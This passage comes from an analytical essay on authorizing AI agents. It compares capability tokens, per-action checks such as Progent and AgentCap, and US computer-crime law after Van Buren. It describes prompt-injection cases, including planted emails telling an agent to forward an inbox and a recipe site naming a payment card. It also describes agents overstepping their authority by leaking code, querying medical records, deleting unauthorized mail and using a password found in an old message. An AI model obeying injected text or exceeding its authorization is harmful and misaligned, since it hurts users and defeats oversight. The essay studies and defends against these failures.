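Under A, the user wants suggestions about what to archive or delete, so she authorizes 1,000 rights to read. The original token has an excess of 2,001. The facet with "read" and "propose" has none, since "propose" gives the assistant no rights over the mailbox. The capability approach fully succeeds here, and it should work in many similar cases. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent whose user asked it to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. A reference that could only read the forum would have prevented this without hindering the task.

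Under B, the user tells the assistant to delete the messages she no longer needs. Suppose there are 300 of them. The assistant needs some right to delete, and its designer has to decide which right to give it.

| Instruction | The assistant holds | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original token | 2,001 | 0 |
| A | "Read" and "propose" | 0 | 0 |
| B | The original token | 1,701 | 0 |
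| B | "Read" and "propose" | 0 | 300 |
| B | "Read", and "delete" for every message | 700 | 0 |
| B | "Read", and "delete" for 240 old promotions, of which she still needs 10 | 10 | 70 |
| B | "Read", and "delete" for exactly the 300 messages | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, access matches authorization exactly. A reference can grant the right to delete a message, but someone has to decide which 300 messages the user no longer needs before creating the facet, and that decision is most of the task. If the user makes it, she has done the work she wanted to delegate. If the assistant makes it, the limits on its access depend on its own judgment, which the facet was meant to avoid relying on.

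Santos-Grueiro's formal model allows for the same problem. He writes $J$ for whether the task really justifies a capability, and $J_{\text{Portico}}$ for the version that software can compute from the contract. Portico enforces only $J_{\text{Portico}}$, and how far it differs from $J$ depends on the quality of the contract. For the facet that covers old promotions, the two differ on the 10 messages the facet wrongly includes and the 70 it leaves out.

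A defender could object that the count relies on a misreading of instruction B. By asking the assistant to decide what she no longer needs, the user arguably authorized it to delete whatever it judges unnecessary, even when it judges wrongly. If so, deleting the expense receipt by mistake is poor work but still authorized, and the facet with "delete" for every message comes much closer to matching what she authorized. I think this is a reasonable reading of many everyday instructions. The match still isn't exact, because the facet also lets the assistant delete messages it has good reason to think she needs, which she presumably didn't authorize.

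### Finer facets, undo and selection by the user

The most direct reply is to make the facet finer. The mail program could restrict deletion to unopened messages from bulk senders that are more than 90 days old and have no attachments. Each condition reduces the excess, and the one about attachments might keep the receipt from being deleted. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies this approach extensively. Its policy engine, which runs outside the model, issues a signed token for each tool call. The sample rule for sending money produces a token that lasts thirty seconds and covers one transfer. The rule also requires the agent to hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must not come solely from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

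AgentCap differs from Hardy's design because its token covers transfers in general and leaves the choice of recipient to a separate check. The name and the right are therefore separate again, as they were at Tymshare. The check works only for the values that the policy's author thought to protect, and some of the attacks that still succeeded in testing used values the policy didn't cover. Yee's mail handle avoids this problem because it refers to one address.

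Detailed rules can also permit too much or too little. AgentCap requires the model to declare a purpose for each call. If the policy allows deletion for tidying the inbox, an assistant under A could declare that purpose and perhaps get its token. Conversely, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that two conflicting rules in their customer-service policy prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer record. Finer facets work well when authorization depends on facts the system stores, such as a message's age or sender. The system doesn't store whether the user still needs a message, so finer facets can reduce the two numbers in the table but not reliably bring them to zero.

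Another reply is to make mistakes reversible. The facet could offer "move to trash" instead of "delete", with thirty days to restore a message. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions GoEX, a system for running agents that combines human oversight with undo. Undo reduces the damage from excess access, but the agent still has that access, and moving messages to the trash under A would still exceed its authorization. The user also has to notice the mistake within thirty days, and no facet can recall an email that somebody has read.

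Undo is more useful when it changes what the user is willing to authorize. She might hesitate to let an assistant permanently delete any messages that look unnecessary, but happily let it move them to the trash. Her authorization then covers messages the assistant trashes by mistake, and a simple facet comes close to matching that authorization.

The third reply applies Yee's file chooser to the assistant's suggestions. The assistant proposes messages, the user ticks the ones she wants to delete, and each tick gives the assistant a reference that can delete only that message. Access matches authorization exactly at the moment she ticks. The method also protects her against the stranger's email, provided she notices the lawyer's thread on the list.

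This only partly resembles designation. In Yee's file chooser, the person already knows which document she wants, whereas here the assistant starts the request and she responds to a list it drew up. She will probably read all the messages if there are five, but with 300 she may well click "select all", and the list then has the weaknesses of the warnings Yee wanted to avoid. Selection works best for a few important actions, such as choosing who receives a payment. For large clean-up jobs, it leaves her doing much of the work that B was supposed to do for her.

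### The cost in completed tasks

Narrower access could make agents less useful, and two projects from 2026 measured whether it does. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, in which an agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala instead of calling tools directly. These programs use variables to hold references to files, the network and other resources. Before the code runs, the compiler tracks which references each piece of code might use and rejects code that uses one it hasn't declared. An agent that asks for a directory gets a reference that works only inside one block of code, which has much the same effect as a revocable forwarder.

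TACIT also handles a problem that simple facets don't solve. An agent might be authorized to read a confidential file and to contact a website, but not to send the file there. TACIT wraps confidential data so that only code holding no references can process it. This code can compute a result, which stays wrapped, but can't send it anywhere. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has a similar aim, but it runs the agent's plan in a special interpreter that tracks data during execution, whereas TACIT checks the code before it runs.

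To test this protection, Odersky and colleagues ran two models on 131 trials each, which included planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Agents completed about as many tasks with TACIT as with ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages, so the gain probably isn't due to narrower access. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, a single model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

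AgentCap led to a larger drop in completed tasks. On AgentDojo, a test suite of office, banking and travel tasks, GPT-4o completed about 3 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with AgentCap, and GPT-5.4 about 7 fewer. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, they completed about 6 and 3 fewer of 51 tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so differences of a few tasks could partly be chance. They also wrote the policies themselves after reading the task descriptions. A company that has to write policies before it knows what its staff will ask for might find that more tasks fail.

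These results make it hard to argue that narrow access is impractical for agents. They are less informative about instructions like B, because the security tests counted leaked secrets and successful attacks, not honest mistakes about what a user wanted. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from TACIT's aims. If the assistant held a reference for deleting messages and used it to delete the expense receipt, the compiler would accept the program.

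## The view that each action should be checked against the task

Narrower access couldn't separate the 300 messages the user no longer needed from the rest of her mailbox, because no setting on a token records what she needs. Some designers therefore accept that an agent will have more access than any single request requires, and have a program outside the agent check each action against the request before letting the action through.

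The main argument for this view is that tokens describe tasks poorly. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for issuing such tokens, limits them with labels such as "files.read". These labels are called scopes, but this section calls them token scopes to distinguish them from the scope of an authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents or when the task ends. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer a quarter of her Citi balance to Chase. Her request is specific, but the amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet. No token scope fixed in advance can express the request, so she has to allow transfers in general.

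There may also be no single narrowest token to issue. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, for which either of two permissions is enough and neither covers everything the other does. An engineer told to grant the least access has no obvious way to choose between them. Checking each action makes the choice less important, because the check can refuse actions the task doesn't need under either permission.

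In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock adds that an agent with a database connection and an outbound link can copy out a whole table before controls tuned to human activity react. He would therefore check each action, before allowing it, against the task and what the agent has already accessed. He would also narrow the agent's access for each task, so this view is compatible with the previous one.

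### What roles and attributes leave out

Role-based access control answers a request in three steps. The system identifies the requester, looks up the roles that an administrator has assigned to them, and checks whether any of those roles carries the permission. For requester $u$, operation $a$ and object $o$:

$$\text{permit}(u,a,o) \iff \exists r:\; r \in \text{roles}(u) \;\land\; (a,o) \in \text{perms}(r).$$

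Attribute-based access control replaces the role lookup with a rule that the system evaluates against current facts. For example, the assistant might be allowed to delete a message if the message belongs to the assistant's user and is more than 90 days old, and the request arrives during office hours. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, criticize roles for not capturing conditions such as time and device type. They also note that a relationship-based system can express roles as groups, and many attribute conditions as conditions on the link between a user and a resource.

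Suppose the user asks at 9:00 which messages she could delete, tells the assistant at 9:04 to delete three of them, and at 9:10 asks for a draft reply to her accountant. A role that supports all this work permits reading, deleting and drafting all day, so at 9:00 it permits deletions that she hasn't authorized. An administrator could change the role between requests, but would have to do so every few minutes and know what the user had just typed.

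A standing role suits a payroll clerk better than an agent because the clerk's duties change slowly. The clerk's employer also relies on controls outside the computer system. Shajari lists supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing one's job among those that make employees' broad access tolerable, and observes that agents don't respond to them as people do.

Attribute-based rules come closer to solving the problem, since a designer can add "current task" to the list of attributes. But someone then has to derive that attribute's value from an instruction such as "delete the messages I no longer need".

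### The cooking assistant and the medical records

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set out what a checker would have to know to decide whether an action is legitimate. They collect it in a context for each time step $t$:

$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_t,\ G).$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory (the actions so far and their results), $M_t$ is the agent's memory, and $E_t$ is the state of outside systems. $S_t$ is the set of sources that the system has authenticated, such as the logged-in user, and $G$ records who may access what.

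Siu and colleagues then define functions that an ideal checker would compute, without claiming that anybody can build one. The first extracts the objective, $o_0$, from the prompt. Two others give yes-or-no judgments:

- $H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the steps so far are consistent with pursuing the objective.
- $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the next action, $a_t$, contributes to the objective.

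In their running example, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest some recipes. The assistant searches a recipe database for popular options, then queries the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions.

| Action | Does the trajectory serve the request? | Does the action serve the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the recipe database | Yes | Yes |
| Query the medical records | Yes | No |

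The assistant has valid access to the medical records, so ordinary access control allows the query. The trajectory test also allows it because the assistant is still working on recipes, and only the test of the single action catches it.

The trajectory test is for gradual drift. In another version, the user asks for a recipe and an order of ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular pan, so the assistant starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the cart. Nobody told it to, and it is now spending money on something other than food. $H_{Tr}$ covers only completed steps, so it can stop the assistant from continuing in the wrong direction, but blocking the first step in that direction depends on $H_a$.

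The definition above doesn't easily justify the verdict on the medical records. $H_a$ is 1 if an action contributes to the objective, and knowing about a nut allergy plainly helps when suggesting recipes. Siu and colleagues answer "no" because the query isn't required, or isn't appropriate, and these are different tests. "Required" would be too strict, since a search of a second recipe database isn't required either. The verdict is plausible mainly because most people expect software to leave their medical records alone unless they say otherwise. That expectation concerns what the user has allowed, and a checker that measured only usefulness would miss it. Similarly, deleting a promotion under instruction A arguably helps the user get the tidy mailbox she seems to want, but she didn't authorize it.

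The framework has two further conditions: instructions must come from authenticated sources, and data may flow only where $G$ permits. To illustrate the condition on sources, Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe website containing the text "use payment method ending in 9876". The assistant, which is ordering ingredients, obeys. They call this a violation although both alignment tests pass, because only the user should choose the card. However, for every source $s$ of an instruction, their combined definition of a secure action requires

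$$H_a = 1 \;\land\; (s \in S_t \;\lor\; H_a = 1).$$

The part in brackets is true whenever the first part is, so the condition on sources never excludes anything, and the payment satisfies the formula. The exception is meant to let an agent follow an outside recipe when its user asks it to. To allow this and still rule out the payment, the definition would need to record which choices the user has kept for herself.

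Checking actions individually can also miss harmful combinations. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the whole repository public. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Silverlock addresses this with a "Trust Ratchet". Before giving an agent data that the policy marks as protected, the system removes certain abilities, such as sending to outside addresses, for the rest of the task. This works only for combinations that someone thought to declare.

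### A model's judgment or a written rule

Siu and colleagues report no experiments, and a working system needs some practical substitute for $H_a$. The main objection is that a language model making the decision can be inconsistent or misled by hostile text, while fixed rules require someone to have written down the purpose beforehand.

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can decide if a tool matches the user's request. In the paper's design, a trusted proxy captures the request before it reaches the agent and sends a copy to the server that issues tokens. When the agent asks for access to a tool, the server compares the tool with the request and issues a token only if they match.

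They built two matchers. The first has a model describe the ideal tool for the task, converts that description and those of all available tools into numerical vectors, and approves the requested tool if it is the closest match and similar enough. The second simply asks a model, GPT-4o, whether the tool suits the task. For tasks needing one tool, the first matcher approved only 55% of the tools that the tasks really needed, and the second approved 99%. El Helou and colleagues then gave the second matcher harder tasks:

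| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

A wrong refusal is more likely to block a task that needs several tools, because an agent that lacks even one of them may be unable to finish. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each task, the rate of wrong refusals reached 78% for tasks that needed three tools. This is close to the 81% expected if a task fails whenever the matcher refuses any of its tools ($1 - 0.57^3 \approx 0.81$). The matcher also approved tools the task didn't need, which made up about 19% of its approvals on three-tool tasks.

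The wording of the request made a large difference. On a public dataset whose requests often list each step, the matcher approved 86% of needed tools even for three-tool tasks. It did worse on requests that only implied the tools, and instructions like B are closer to those. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o. But the incorrect tool requests in these tests were random, so the results don't show how the matcher would handle an attacker who picks a plausible tool.

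Matching is also coarse because the matcher uses a tool's name and description, so under B it would presumably approve "delete message" without checking which message. The IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft specification for tying tokens to an approved task, acknowledges a similar limit. It treats task-bound tokens as sufficient for low-risk work with narrow authority, but calls for a separate runtime layer to evaluate individual actions when the consequences are serious.

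*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses fixed rules. For each test task, the researchers listed the permitted actions and resources, and the service checked every call against that list. The agent's model could not add to the list. This check gives the same answer every time, but the paper states that the check doesn't infer anything from the user's words.

Written rules are practical when tasks recur. Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares payment records with a company's ledgers. Someone writes a template once, stating which tables the agent may read and where it may post its summary, and every run uses it. The work of writing templates therefore grows with the number of kinds of task, not with the number of runs. Few templates would fit the requests of the mailbox user, who types something new every few minutes.

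### Progent: a model proposes and fixed code enforces

A common reply to the objection is to have a model turn the request into a written policy and ordinary code apply that policy to each action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed an early version, in which software converts everyday instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow sending a Slack message when the recipient is alice". The code refuses a call if any rule forbids it or no rule allows it. The agent then receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

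A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed procedures, checks whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If it does, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval.

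In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding three tools. This expansion needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, and the restriction takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to follow it, the code blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. If the model also follows it and adds a rule allowing the email, the solver flags that rule as an expansion.

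On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer, and the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show mainly that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, and they don't measure the protection that user approval adds. The first policy alone reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

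*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update to loosen the policy. This remains possible when updates are approved automatically, but Shi and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the updates raised the attack success rate only slightly. No attacks succeeded when a simulated careful reviewer checked the updates. Only 6% of the proposed changes would have loosened the policy, so a real reviewer might not have many requests to check.

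The division of work partly answers the objection. Once the policy exists, a person can inspect it, and the code applies it consistently. But the code would apply a wrong policy just as consistently, and the model still has to interpret the request.

### One deletion in the mailbox

Suppose the mailbox assistant runs behind a check like Progent's and tries to delete message 412, a receipt the user needs for an expense claim. The shop that sent it also sends promotions.

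| Stage | Instruction A: suggest what to delete | Instruction B: delete what I no longer need |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | Read any message | Read or delete any message |
| After the assistant reads the mailbox | No change | Delete only the 300 messages on a list the model draws up, which includes 412 |
| Requested action | Delete message 412 | Delete message 412 |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow |

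The code decides using the current policy, the name of the tool and the message number. Under A, no rule allows deletion, so the code refuses the call. This improves on the token, which permits the deletion under both instructions. If the model later proposed a rule allowing deletion, the solver would flag it as an expansion, and the user could reject it.

Under B, the check only confirms that 412 is on the list. It doesn't have the text of the message, the reason the message is listed, or any information about the expense claim. The model that made the list could read the word "receipt", but unless the claim is mentioned somewhere in the mailbox, it has no evidence that the user still has to file it.

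The solver doesn't help here either, because replacing "any message" with a list of 300 removes permissions, and Progent applies such a change without asking anybody. The stranger who wants the lawyer's thread deleted could exploit this. If the stranger's email persuades the model to keep that thread on the list, the change still counts as a narrowing. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and they warn that ambiguous requests can produce policies that are too broad.

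A stricter first policy could forbid deletions until the user approves the list. She would then be back to reviewing 300 messages, and just as tempted to click "select all".

### Authority that depends on current evidence

An agent can also become less trustworthy between one action and the next. Shajari's assurance-conditioned authorization is designed for this problem. The principal declares a ceiling, $A$, on what the agent may ever do. At time $t$ the agent has an effective authority, $A_{\text{eff}}(t)$, which must satisfy

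$$A_{\text{eff}}(t) \preceq A,$$

where $\preceq$ means "no more permissive in any respect".

The system computes the agent's effective authority from evidence about the agent, such as test results. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. The evidence that counts is used to support claims about the agent, such as that it trades safely in ordinary markets, and the principal's policy determines how much authority those claims justify. If a market crash makes the old tests inapplicable, the agent might lose permission to place orders and be allowed only to recommend them, even though its model and credentials have not changed. New evidence can restore its authority, but never above the ceiling.

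Each change in effective authority gets a new version number. Suppose the system approves and queues an order under version 41, and the agent's trading limit then falls, creating version 42. When the order arrives, the gateway rejects it because its approval is out of date, and the order needs a new decision.

For the mailbox, the user might set a ceiling that includes permanent deletion because the current model did well in tests. If the vendor replaces the model, those tests no longer apply, and the user could limit the assistant to moving messages to the trash until someone tests the new one. Progent's policy would not change, because the request and the mailbox are still the same.

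Shajari's scenario tests confirmed that the prototype refused actions by default, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not whether the evidence justifies the level of authority those rules grant. Shajari also accepts that writing a requirement into the system protects nobody if software can't reliably observe or enforce it. "Keep the messages I still need" is one such requirement.

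## Computer crime law after Van Buren and the view that the technical gate sets the limit

Software outside an agent can enforce only the limits it can observe. Some people conclude that only those limits should count. On this view, an assistant whose token covers deletion is authorized to delete, and a user who objects should issue a narrower token. The best support for this view comes from American computer crime law, where courts have had to decide when it is a crime for someone to obtain information they are able to reach.

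### Two offenses in one statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and rewrote it in 1986. Under its broadest provision, it is a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The provision covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and victims who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss can sue them.

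The Act doesn't define "without authorization", but the phrase typically applies to an outsider who breaks into a computer he has no permission to use at all. The Act does define "exceeds authorized access", which applies to insiders. The person must "access a computer with authorization" and then use that access "to obtain or alter information in the computer" that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

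The definition's last phrase causes the difficulty. A bank clerk may be entitled to open a customer's file to answer a complaint but not out of curiosity. The definition doesn't obviously settle whether opening it out of curiosity is a federal crime.

### The sergeant's search and the word "so"

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office. The FBI then set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in to the police database from his patrol car with his own valid credentials and ran the search. He had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months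 in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Both sides agreed that he was authorized to use the database and had the right to obtain license-plate records from it. They disagreed about whether he was, in the statute's words, "entitled *so* to obtain" this particular record.

Van Buren argued that "so" refers to the only method the definition has mentioned, which is using a computer one is authorized to access. On his reading, an employee who may open Folder Y on her office computer can open it for any reason without breaking this law, but she breaks it if she opens Folder X, which is closed to her. The government argued that "so" covers the circumstances in which a person obtains information, including any explicitly communicated limits. On that reading, the employee could lawfully open Folder Y in the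 morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help write a résumé to send to a competitor.

Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, accepted Van Buren's reading because "so" normally refers to something already stated, and the definition states no limit on purpose. The government objected that "so" would add nothing under this reading. Barrett answered with the example of an employee who downloads personnel files that are closed to her on the computer but that she could get on paper from human resources. Without "so", the employee could argue in her defense that she was entitled to the information. Barrett also pointed out that the 1984 law had expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and that Congress later removed the reference to purpose.

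The majority concluded that both offenses involve a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot access a computer, and the same is true of each area within it. The license-plate records were open to Van Buren, so he did not exceed authorized access as the Act defines it, even though he obtained them for an improper purpose.

### Notice, lenity and predictability

The majority also worried that the government's reading would criminalize commonplace computer use. Employers commonly restrict work computers to business use, so an employee who read the news on her work computer would commit a federal crime. The reading could also cover people who break a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook. The government replied that it had historically prosecuted only serious misconduct, but in its charging policy it advised only that prosecution "may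 not be warranted" for some breaches of terms of service.

Under the government's reading, small differences in the wording of a department's policy could also determine whether an officer committed a crime. One police department might forbid officers to search a database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use its information for private purposes. The government conceded that the Act covers improper access but not later misuse, so an officer who ran Van Buren's search would have broken the Act in the first department but not in the second.

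A gate avoids these problems fairly well. An employee who tries to open a locked folder learns at once that it is closed to her, but she may never have read the policy that forbids her to open it. Orin Kerr, an American law professor whose work the majority cited, mentions a study in which only 1.4% of users fully read the license agreements for their software. A gate also works the same way no matter who drafted the employee handbook.

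Van Buren also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The majority didn't rely on the rule because it found the text clear enough without it. Lenity may still be a good reason for other courts to prefer a narrow test in doubtful cases.

### What can close a gate

Justice Thomas, who dissented with two colleagues, accepted the majority's account of "so" and based his argument on "entitled". He argued that a valet is entitled to use a customer's car to park it but not to take it for a joyride, and that an employee is entitled to pull the fire alarm if there is a fire but not if she just wants to delay a meeting she hasn't prepared for. He thought the same reasoning applied to a database, so Van Buren, who was entitled to search it only for law enforcement, was not entitled to search it for another purpose.

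The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let $E(u,f,c)$ mean that person $u$ is entitled to obtain file $f$ by computer in circumstances $c$, and let $c_0$ be the actual circumstances. For Thomas, a person exceeds authorized access if

$$\neg E(u,f,c_0).$$

He accused the majority of requiring instead that

$$\forall c\; \neg E(u,f,c),$$

so that one legitimate use of a file would protect every other use. A scientist who may open nuclear weapon designs for her work would not exceed authorized access by opening them to help an unfriendly country. But an employee who played a round of solitaire would, if her employer had banned everyone from the games folder. The majority denied that its test had this form and maintained that "so" refers to a single circumstance, obtaining the information by using one's computer. It didn't explain why the scientist would be liable, though other laws would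 presumably apply to her.

The solitaire example works only if a written ban can close a gate. The majority declined in footnote 8 to decide whether the test depends only on technological limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". If only technological limits count, the solitaire player is not liable unless her employer has locked the folder. If policies also count, an employer can close Folder X with a memo, and an employee's criminal liability again depends on workplace rules.

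In the next footnote, the majority leans toward a technological test, noting that the Act's ban on selling passwords concerns whether a user's credentials let him through a gate. It doesn't answer the question it had just left open.

### Why the ruling doesn't settle what the sergeant was allowed to do

*Van Buren* decided only whether the sergeant was liable under one statute, not whether he was allowed to run the search. Barrett acknowledges in her opinion that he plainly violated his department's policy, and the department could still have disciplined him. In the terms used for agents, he could run the search but was not authorized to.

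The majority conceded that the government's argument might have had merit if the phrase "exceeds authorized access" had stood alone. But it relied on the Act's definition, which can differ from the ordinary meaning, so the case is weak support for a general claim that authorization extends as far as access. If someone sued the mailbox assistant's vendor under the CFAA for the deletions under instruction A, the vendor might have a good defense because the token covered deletion. That defense would not address the user's complaint that she had asked only for suggestions.

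A survey by Matthew Kugler, which Kerr discusses, suggests that many people treat authorization and criminal liability as separate questions. Kugler gave 593 American adults short descriptions of computer use and asked how far each person had authorization, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). An employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons scored 2.32 on average. Yet 60% of respondents wanted no punishment for him, and another 32% chose something like a parking ticket. Kerr takes this as evidence that lay opinions about authorization are a poor guide to criminal liability. The limits of criminal liability also seem to be a poor guide to what people think someone is authorized to do.

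### Trespass norms and the owner's consent

*Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) proposed instead that social norms should determine which access is criminal. Statutes on physical trespass barely explain which entries they forbid, because most people already know. A home is closed to strangers, while a flower shop is open to them during business hours. Customers may enter the shop through the door but not through the chimney. Someone with a key may enter only as the owner has permitted. In an Oregon case, an employee who had been given a key to his boss's house to feed the pets committed trespass when he used it to enter for another reason.

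Computers have few settled norms of this kind, so Kerr recommends that courts choose good ones. His main rule is that when an owner requires authentication, access is authorized only for the authenticated user or someone acting as that user's agent. He treats published web pages as open to everyone. Terms of use, hard-to-guess web addresses and blocks on particular IP addresses are only "speed bumps", which visitors can pass without trespassing. Once the owner has told a user that his account is canceled, any further access through it is unauthorized, even if the password still works.

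This test begins with a technical gate but also considers whether the person using a password is acting for the account holder. Kerr once gave an assistant his password so she could collect students' assignments from a Gmail account, and he considers her access authorized because she was acting for him. He contrasts her with Brian Rich, who secretly bought a LendingTree customer's login from one of the customer's employees and used it for his own benefit. The server would accept both passwords, much as Clarke's cash machine would pay both the child and the thief.

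Kerr's rule lets an account holder use her own account for any reason without trespassing, so Van Buren would have been acquitted under it, as under the majority's. But anyone who borrows her password has permission only while acting on her behalf. For access to be a crime, the person must also know, or at least hope, that the facts make it unauthorized. A former employee who hasn't heard that the company revoked her account would not be guilty for using it.

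In *Consenting to Computer Use*, Grimmelmann (2016) argues that authorization depends on what owners allow, and that courts have wrongly tried to define it by looking at what users do. He distinguishes the uses an owner has shown she consents to, which is a question of fact, from the uses courts should treat her as having consented to, which is a question of law. For example, if a website owner objected to left-handed visitors, a court could still refuse to give that objection any effect in criminal law.

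This distinction helps to explain how Barrett and Thomas could agree that the police department had not consented to paid searches, yet disagree about whether the CFAA enforces that limit. Under Grimmelmann's approach, the criminal law can be narrow without courts having to pretend that the department allowed the search. His approach is less predictable than a technical-gate test, however, because someone has to work out what the owner conveyed and which of her limits should count.

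### The firewall that let a stranger in

Misconfigured systems are a good test of these theories because they allow things their owners never meant to allow. Paige Thompson, a former software engineer, wrote programs to find servers on Amazon's cloud whose firewalls passed on commands from outsiders. According to prosecutors, she sent commands that made the servers return security credentials belonging to Amazon's customers. She then used the credentials to copy the customers' data and to mine cryptocurrency on their rented servers. The Justice Department's superseding indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson*, alleged that she copied the data of about 100 million Capital One credit card applicants.

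Thompson argued that the servers had automatically granted her authorization, even if their owners had made a mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022). The court held that only a computer's owner or a similar authority can authorize access, and that being technically able to get in is not the same as being authorized. It cited an earlier case about a former employee whose login still worked, in which both sides had accepted that any use of the login after he left would be without authorization.

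Thompson's stronger argument was that anyone with a scanner could have found the servers, so entering them was like visiting a public website. The court said that after *Van Buren*, a server that is not meant to be public but has no authentication falls in a "gray area." It didn't need to resolve the question because prosecutors also alleged that she had used stolen credentials. A jury convicted her of computer intrusion later that year.

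The theories lead to different conclusions about each step she took. Kerr and Grimmelmann published their essays before the case, so their columns in the table show how their arguments would apply to its facts.

| Step | If the gate is whatever the computer lets through | Kerr's authentication rule | The owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a server that answers outside requests | Authorized | Probably authorized if she sends only ordinary requests | Uncertain, because an open server may look like an invitation |
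| Her commands make the server return credentials | Authorized | Unauthorized, because she exploits a fault to get past authentication | Unauthorized, because the owner has not agreed to give them to her |
| She uses the credentials to copy data | Authorized | Unauthorized, because she is neither the account holder nor the account holder's agent | Unauthorized |

The second column can't be right as a general rule. Every successful intrusion ends with a computer letting the intruder in, so a test based only on what the computer allowed would legalize all of them. Defenders of the gate view can sensibly reply that a broken gate is different from an open one, but they then have to say whom the gate was supposed to admit, and that depends on what the owner decided. Likewise, the mailbox assistant got in with an administrator's password from an old message, but nobody entitled to share the password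 had given it to the assistant.

The gate metaphor has caused some confusion. The Washington court described the gates as "up" for Thompson, meaning closed to her, but Thomas had used "up" to mean open, as at a parking garage.

### Public profiles, a borrowed password and the meaning of "loss"

Courts have since applied *Van Buren* to other kinds of access. hiQ, a data analytics company, collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn demanded that it stop. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit reaffirmed a preliminary injunction that prevented LinkedIn from denying hiQ access to those profiles, as the law blog IP Update reports in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act/CFAA*. The court reasoned that a public web page has no gate. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only the CFAA. Although hiQ's scraping probably did not violate that law, a lower court later found that it breached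 LinkedIn's user agreement.

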